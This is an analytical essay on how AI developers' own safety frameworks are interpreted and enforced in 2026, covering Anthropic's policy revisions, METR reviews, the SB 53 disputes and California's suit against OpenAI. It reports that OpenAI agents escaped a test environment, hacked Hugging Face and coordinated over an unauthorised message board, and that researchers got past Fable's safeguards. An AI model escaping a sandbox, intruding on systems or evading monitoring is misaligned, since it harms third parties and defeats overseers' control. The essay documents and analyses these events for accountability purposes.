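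A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic did not mention the dropped clause in its main list of revisions, but discussed it in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy lacked.

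So there were two disputes, over whether the old clause still applied and over what it would take to "define" a level, and Anthropic could decide both. Its answers may well have been reasonable, since a company that has learned more about the risks should be able to improve a two-year-old plan. But an outsider who had relied on the 2023 clause had nobody to appeal to.

Anthropic made a larger change to its policy in February 2026. The 2023 version had committed the company to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post from TechTrenches, version 3.0 dropped this commitment and introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer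 made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy was a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it would like every developer to be required to do. It promises a risk report every three to six months and says it will "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review of those reports. A reviewer would struggle to find a breach of that last clause, because almost any effort counts as working towards something.

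In April 2025, OpenAI made its own framework conditional on what competitors do. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, would announce the adjustment, and would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This reciprocity still carries the risk of mistaken retaliation, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable.

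Kaplan's reason for dropping the pause is serious. A developer that stops alone falls behind its competitors and may leave the world no safer. But a pause clause has no effect until pausing would hurt the company, and if the company can delete the clause at that point, nobody else can rely on it.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost much by the revision. According to TechTrenches, the company raised $30 billion in the same month at a valuation of $380 billion, and another $65 billion in May at $965 billion. The post claims no causal link, and investors may have had other reasons to buy. But they are among the few parties who could have made the revision costly, and there is little sign that they did.

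A developer can take its own safety rules seriously. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it had failed the company's safety requirements, Israel National News reported. Days before the White House meeting, OpenAI also halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one of them escaped its test environment. These decisions presumably cost a good deal of money, and they are evidence against the view that self-interpreted norms are worthless. But an outsider can't tell from them what will happen next time, when the same people will interpret the same rules under different commercial pressure.

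### METR and Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Some developers have gone further and invited outsiders to judge them, in the most prominent cases METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they bill for use.

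METR has been willing to publicly criticise companies that invite its reviews. In May 2026 it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. This was closer to an adequacy assessment than to a compliance audit, because METR was judging the strength of the argument. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

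In the autumn the disagreement centred on one threshold in Anthropic's policy, "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode in written form, explains it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. The threshold is met if Anthropic either observes such a speed-up or expects one. By then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development, so it matters in practice when the threshold is met and who decides that it has been.

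According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, though it believed the speed-up so far was "less than a factor of 2". It then gave METR about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, to investigate this using internal data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. It gave very little weight to informal polls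 in which staff said AI made them up to twelve times as fast.

METR could correct Anthropic's estimate only because it had access to the company's unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models the company had not released.

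On the same day as its main report, METR published a review of the August risk report's section on automated research. METR and Anthropic were not far apart on the numbers. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's calculation using Anthropic's private figures gave 1.97. That is technically less than a factor of 2, but few readers of the August report would have guessed it was that close.

Even when the measurement is agreed, someone has to decide whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only the part caused by AI. Suppose the pace is 1.97 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Then AI contributes about 0.78 of the extra 0.97, which alone would make the pace about 1.8 times the old one. A strict reader could say that only acceleration caused by AI counts, so Anthropic had not reached the threshold. Another reader could say that faster progress leaves less time for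 safety work whatever its cause, that 1.97 is indistinguishable from 2 given the error bars, and that anyone expecting the trend to continue had to declare the threshold crossed already. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, took the second view. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra wrote that on their reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

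Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, gave its own answer in filings with the US securities regulator. In an earlier version, the company warned that it might soon reach the threshold but said it had not found any current model that exceeded it, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

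Because Anthropic relied on expectation, it could accept that it had met the threshold without conceding that its August statement was wrong or that METR's reading was correct. METR's report may have hastened the decision, but it is hard to be sure because the company had already been telling investors that the threshold was near. Either way, Anthropic itself decided when it had crossed the threshold, on what grounds, and what to do next. 80,000 Hours reports that, about its next steps, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications.

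Anthropic also controlled what the public could check. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to trust its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster.

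That argument has merit, because a fully transparent review of dangerous progress could spread the progress. But within days, the redactions were limiting outside scrutiny. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that one unusually large training run had distorted the benchmark trend, and that without it the pace was only about 1.4 times the old one. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark trend was just the main part Anthropic had left unredacted. Shlegeris may be right, but Ord cannot examine the evidence that would show it. The economist Karthik Tadepalli ran a partial check on public data, expecting to cast doubt on the finding, and came away convinced.

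### The Hugging Face incident and METR's inquiry

According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test inside a closed environment, but they got out and went looking for the answers. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that they also gained access to a cluster of computers inside OpenAI, and that the wider episode went on for about two months before anyone at the company understood what the agents were doing.

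The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, a week after the disclosure, METR called for independent researchers to lead investigations of such incidents, or at least review them in depth. METR said these researchers should be able to run the models concerned and analyse the training data to find out what caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

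OpenAI allowed a much smaller inquiry. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice when the first data proved insufficient. OpenAI set the terms, and the investigators focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and made unavailable to its own researchers too.

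The investigators also used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to analyse the records with AI, because there were far too many to read themselves. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the analysis used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told reporters that the analysis was often swayed by the agents' own reasoning and was "very credulous". This is a more serious problem than OpenAI's funding, because the inquiry was examining whether the agents had acted deceptively.

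Even so, the 91-page report was the fullest account of the incident at the time. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated a multi-day attack through a shared message board that nobody had authorised. OpenAI published its own 38-page report alongside it, covering the whole two months in less depth. The investigators opened by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces this statement, which Anthropic's reviewers could not have made.

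METR investigated how the agents behaved. Its report includes many facts relevant to whether OpenAI had kept to its own safety framework and whether its safeguards had been adequate, but METR did not rule on either question.

### Access on the developer's terms

Developers have given METR quite different terms, and the differences don't all favour the same company. In early 2026, before the two inquiries, METR ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and information for a joint report on the risks of agents used inside AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sets out the conditions.

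| Review | Access | Limits | Control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Most capable internal models and non-public information | A company could leave silently before approving the use of its information | Companies could redact or anonymise their information but not veto the report |
| OpenAI incident, July and August 2026 | Six days on site | Mostly one week of events; no use of the main model | OpenAI could redact; METR stated whether this affected its conclusions |
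| Anthropic's research speed, August to October 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive | Anthropic could redact anything; METR could say that it had, and whether findings depended on the missing parts |

The pilot's terms improved on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval, but METR acknowledged that the new terms still fell short of robust accountability. The worst was probably the one that let companies leave silently, because a company that didn't like where the review was heading could have withdrawn without readers ever knowing it had taken part.

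For METR, depending on a company for access may be a bigger problem than depending on it for money. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and OpenAI's credits were worth a little over 0.5% of that, so METR could probably have paid for them itself. But it could not have bought access to OpenAI's offices, and it will need another invitation next time. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who backed two new state laws on AI evaluators, has heard evaluators say that they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. She worries about what they leave unsaid, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

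METR's published criticism is some evidence against the worry that invited reviewers hold back, at least for METR. In May it told Anthropic that the company's reasoning was inadequate, and in August Anthropic let it back in with better access. In separate three-week exercises, METR staff also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. A smaller evaluator with one or two clients might be less willing to criticize them, and since nobody can see the criticisms that reviewers withhold, we can't tell from METR's record how common the problem is.

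More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in 2026 proposing that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, and that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. Others, including Anthropic, favour a common fund to pay evaluators, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient one as bond sellers did before the 2008 financial crisis. These changes would make a reviewer's opinion more trustworthy but not final, and a developer could still decline to be reviewed.

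METR has no power to punish, but that alone doesn't rule it out as a common interpreter. The interpreter in Hadfield and Weingast's model can't punish anyone either, but the buyers all expect one another to follow it and can see the conduct it rules on. Customers, insurers and governments, however, have not agreed to treat METR's reading of Anthropic's threshold as authoritative, and with most of the evidence redacted, they would struggle to judge whether they should. METR's finding of November 2026 changed what many people believed about AI progress, but Anthropic was still free to adopt a different reading of the same policy.

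The nearest thing to an outside consequence in the Anthropic case came from securities law, which has nothing to do with AI safety. A company that misleads investors in a share offering can be liable to them. This gave Anthropic a reason to be careful about its threshold in a securities filing, a reason it did not have in a policy it could rewrite. That liability protects investors against false statements, but it would not help anyone harmed by a risk the company had accurately disclosed.

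OpenAI also faced scrutiny that did not require its consent. CBS News reported that California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident and later subpoenaed the company.

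## State laws that bind each company to its own safety framework

Since January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, created this power. The law requires the largest developers to write their own safety rules and makes those rules enforceable, but adds few detailed rules itself. A court might therefore consider an outsider's claim that a company has misread its framework.

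### What SB 53 requires

The law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model above its computing threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced by Public.Law).

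The statute lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the company decide the content. The framework has to describe, for instance, how the company uses national and international standards, how it defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what mitigations it applies. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of an incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. A company could meet the requirement to define thresholds by setting one so high that none of its models would reach it for years.

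SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore allows changes like Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause development.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Because SB 53 sets penalties per violation, rather than per day as the FRONTIER Act would, a court might have to decide whether a month without a required safeguard is one violation or thirty. The total could still be large if the court counted each day separately.

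SB 53 does less to establish whether a developer has complied. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and any third-party involvement, but it doesn't have to involve a third party, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Some employees can help fill the gap, because the law protects staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents if they report violations to the attorney general, according to Latham & Watkins. SB 1047, a broader California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a section on third-party audits, which SB 53 left out. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* reported that SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, predicted that audits could return under the next governor.

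Each company writes its own norm and is the first to interpret it. The attorney general decides whether to challenge that interpretation, and a court has the final say. Unlike METR, the court would be a common interpreter with real authority, but it would be interpreting a different text for each company. Anthropic would learn little about what its own framework requires from a ruling on a clause in OpenAI's, since the two companies use different levels, thresholds and vocabulary. In the Hadfield and Weingast model, people can predict the next ruling from the reasons for the last one, which is harder when every defendant has written its own rules.

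### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The law's first public test came five weeks after it took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, with a safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. According to Fortune (2026), the framework commits OpenAI to putting safeguards in place before it releases a High model.

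OpenAI was not sure that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High capability. The model had passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, and it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. But it solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage scenarios run by Irregular, an outside security lab. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out High capability and would therefore take a precautionary approach.

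The disputed clause concerns one of the safeguards that a High rating requires. The framework calls for safeguards against "misalignment for large-scale internal deployment", as Fortune (2026) worded it when the issue came up again in July. They are meant to catch a model that is working against its developers, perhaps by deceiving them or hiding what it can do, while the company's staff are using it. Most of OpenAI's cyber safeguards are instead meant to stop customers from misusing a model.

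The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the requirement literally. OpenAI had rated the model High, a High rating called for misalignment safeguards, and OpenAI didn't appear to have them. On this reading, the company had broken its framework and therefore SB 53. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group also noted that OpenAI said in the system card's introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

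In a note in the same document, OpenAI had written that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal use of a High cyber model required these safeguards. It said it had meant that they are needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It promised to make this more explicit in future versions. A spokesperson said the company was confident that it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

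Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him from "reading the relevant docs." He said OpenAI seemed to be calling them ambiguous rather than admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

The two sides largely agree on what OpenAI did. It had been monitoring its internal models for five months, and the system covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools. But the monitoring was asynchronous, meaning that it reviewed activity after the fact and couldn't block it. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. If the Midas Project's reading is right, that acknowledgment nearly proves a breach. Under OpenAI's reading, whether there was a breach depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy.

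OpenAI's condition has a sensible rationale. A model that hacks well but loses track of its task after an hour would struggle to copy itself to an outside server or to sabotage a research programme over several weeks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found low rates of covert deceptive behaviour in OpenAI's model.

OpenAI could not say with much confidence whether its condition was met, because it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy or set a threshold for it. It relied on other benchmarks as proxies. The spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" the capability on those proxies and that internal experts had confirmed this. Yet in the system card, OpenAI interpreted the hacking results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also saw the model produce novel findings after tens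 of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, but concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it couldn't measure that properly. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, even its own reading of the clause might have required the safeguards. OpenAI could answer that the proxy tests were positive for hacking and negative for autonomy, which is a fair distinction if the proxies are reliable.

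It is hard to predict how a judge would rule. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project, since OpenAI wrote the framework. But they are also reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed its reading of the framework in a note in the system card, which would probably help it against a separate charge under SB 53 that it misled the public about its compliance. The note is much weaker evidence of what the framework meant before February, because OpenAI published it with the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing anything that depended on it.

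No authority has publicly settled the matter. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on potential or ongoing investigations, even to confirm or deny them. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some experts asked whether the company had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was still monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. The state has announced no finding on GPT-5.3-Codex.

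Prosecutors have good reasons to keep investigations confidential. But only California's attorney general can ask a court for a final ruling on what SB 53 requires, and the attorney general can decline without giving a reason. A customer or insurer that wants to act on a breach is therefore in much the same position as before the law. It can read the Midas Project's argument and OpenAI's, and guess which one others will believe.

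### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and later incidents, but under laws other than SB 53. He filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance.

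The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also claims public nuisance, which is something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

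The state alleges that about 700 agents took part in an attack lasting roughly two and a half days. It says OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it experiments with and trains its models. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks.

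OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the company had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

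The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 forbids, but it uses this allegation to argue that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a claim of unlawful business practice can rest on a breach of another statute. However, the state does not seek SB 53's own penalties in either of the two claims.

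The choice probably has more to do with the other remedies than with the penalties. The state wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53 provides a civil penalty when a company breaks its framework. California is also asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants and 80 incidents, each counted once, that comes to $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count many more violations, for instance one for every misled customer.

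Suing for nuisance also spares the state an argument about what OpenAI promised. Under SB 53, Bonta's lawyers would have to establish what the framework required of an experimental model inside the company, and they would again have to deal with the "in conjunction with" reading. To prove a nuisance, they have to persuade a judge that the testing was unreasonably dangerous under a body of law OpenAI can't rewrite, regardless of what the company wrote in its own documents. That is much closer to assessing adequacy than to auditing compliance.

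The attack on Hugging Face may fit SB 53 badly, so the attorney general does not necessarily consider the law unenforceable. A framework under SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, and the attack came nowhere near the thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law's definition of a critical safety incident also excludes many break-ins that injure nobody. Still, the largest enforcement action so far against a frontier developer over the safety of its testing rests mainly on norms that the developer did not write.

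The term "unreasonably dangerous" in those norms is at least as open to interpretation as "adequate", and a developer can't look up in advance how isolated a test environment has to be. The first few rulings would clarify the standard, but they would come years after the conduct they concerned. With a self-written framework, a company at least knows beforehand what it must do.

Four nonprofits took the same approach four days before the state sued, bringing a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe and argues that no reliable method exists to control their systems. If a court accepted that argument, a developer could comply fully with its framework and still lose. The nonprofits could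 not have sued for SB 53's penalties.

California's complaint also suggests that it is hard for a state to check the facts. It alleges that OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so. If the state's account is accurate, the investigators OpenAI invited in for six days may have seen more of the relevant records than the attorney general, who has the power to demand them.

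### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's, and each adds to how compliance is checked. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. As in California, large developers write and publish their own safety plans. They must report an incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also planned an office within its Department of Financial Services to assess large developers.

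That office could help in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. An attorney general's main options are to sue or stay silent. A standing office with technical staff could ask a company, before it releases a model, what an unclear clause in its framework means, and then hold the company to its answer. This would be a modest form of common interpretation, and much cheaper than a lawsuit.

The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This state-written norm would have applied to every large developer, regardless of what its safety plan said. The agreement with Hochul removed the prohibition.

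Illinois's 2026 law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits from 2028, which neither SB 53 nor the voluntary commitments had secured.

Critics object that the Illinois law sets few qualifications for auditors. This matters because auditors have to interpret so much. Someone auditing OpenAI for 2026 would need to decide whether the misalignment clause depended on long-range autonomy, and then whether a model had that autonomy, with no agreed test for it. An accountant with no experience of AI could easily accept the company's word on both questions, and so could a competent specialist who hoped to be hired again. California's SB 813, a separate measure on private verifiers, deals with who is fit to do this work.

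Even two good auditors could read the same clause differently, and an annual audit might not cover a model until many months after its release. Congress could also override all three state laws before the first Illinois audit.

### Trusting companies to write the rules

The best defence of these laws starts from how little anyone outside the companies knows. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which regulating AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Because the companies have much of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies then verify their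 claims.

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute offers some support for this. Outsiders could argue about the clause only because OpenAI had published its framework, its test results, the limits of its monitoring and its reading of the disputed words. A rule written by the state in 2025 might well have contained nothing useful about long-range autonomy. However, OpenAI was publishing system cards before SB 53 existed, so the law isn't responsible for all of that evidence, though it did add a legal reason to care whether the documents were true.

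The "verify" half is much less developed. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. They call SB 53 a first step. Some of them have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject, including Anthropic and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law. These moves illustrate how much of the relevant expertise is concentrated in a few organisations, though they are no reason to dismiss the argument.

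Critics think the trust is misplaced. The Midas Project objects that companies both grade their own work and write the "(largely inadequate) standards they're graded against". Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the apparent violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: a company may adopt whatever plan it likes and change it as needed, as long as it doesn't break the plan or lie about it.

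A law of this kind also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose two developers each use a model rated High for cyber capability internally, with the same after-the-fact monitoring. One developer's framework says it will never do this without controls that can block the model's actions, while the other's says only that it will "consider appropriate safeguards". The danger to the public is the same, but only the first developer has broken its framework, so it will probably make the next version vaguer.

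OpenAI's promised revision is a milder example. Mentioning long-range autonomy in the clause would make it clearer, but would also confirm the less demanding of the two readings. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in SB 53's second month. There is no evidence that it did so out of fear of the law, but a cautious lawyer would have recommended the same change.

Publicity discourages vagueness to some extent, since rivals, journalists and customers can all see when a framework gets weaker. The statute also helps a little, because a framework that described no thresholds would presumably not satisfy the duty to write one. Singer and colleagues treat the required level of detail as one of the main choices California still has to make. If the state required more detail, companies would gain less from being vague, but officials would then be writing part of the norm themselves.

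OpenAI now supports something like that. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wants the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These duties would apply to every covered developer regardless of what its framework included, and OpenAI could not remove them by editing its own framework.

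OpenAI may have made the request partly out of self-interest. It said that its own new controls had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a rule that imposed similar costs on its competitors would help it keep its lead. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could make it harder for new companies to compete with established ones, but also thought the protections might be necessary. The smallest developers would avoid the cost as long as California kept its $500 million revenue threshold.

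## How the US government restricted models in 2026 without an agreed standard

California's attorney general sued OpenAI almost four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The federal government acted much faster that summer. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that took two of its newest models offline the same evening. Two weeks later, OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back from general release at officials' request. No agency had published a standard that either company could have consulted to avoid these restrictions.

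### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which described a much less restrictive arrangement. It gave security agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days and choose with them which "trusted partners" would get the model early. The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to other trusted partners, which may come weeks before the public release. The law firm King & Spalding instead describes the officials' access as coming before public release.

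Whether the order covers a model depends only on the model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold using a classified benchmark, after consulting other officials. One official would then decide what one term means for everyone, but customers and insurers could not use a classified threshold to predict the director's next decision.

The order's bar on mandatory licensing is narrow. It provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises such a requirement, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws. A White House official later described the bar more broadly, as ruling out any compulsory federal licence for releasing AI models. A Commerce Department lawyer could fairly conclude from the text that export controls were still available, though Anthropic could fairly reply that a president who had just renounced licensing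 would not expect a department to demand a licence ten days later. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so Anthropic could not have sued over a breach of it.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British government and private testers had all probed Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

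Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

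Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation covering exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services.

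Neither fits easily. The regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and a person who types a question into Fable never receives the model. The government might answer, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, that a foreign laboratory could ask the model enough questions to train a copy on its replies.

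The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, would neither confirm nor deny this to Congress. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

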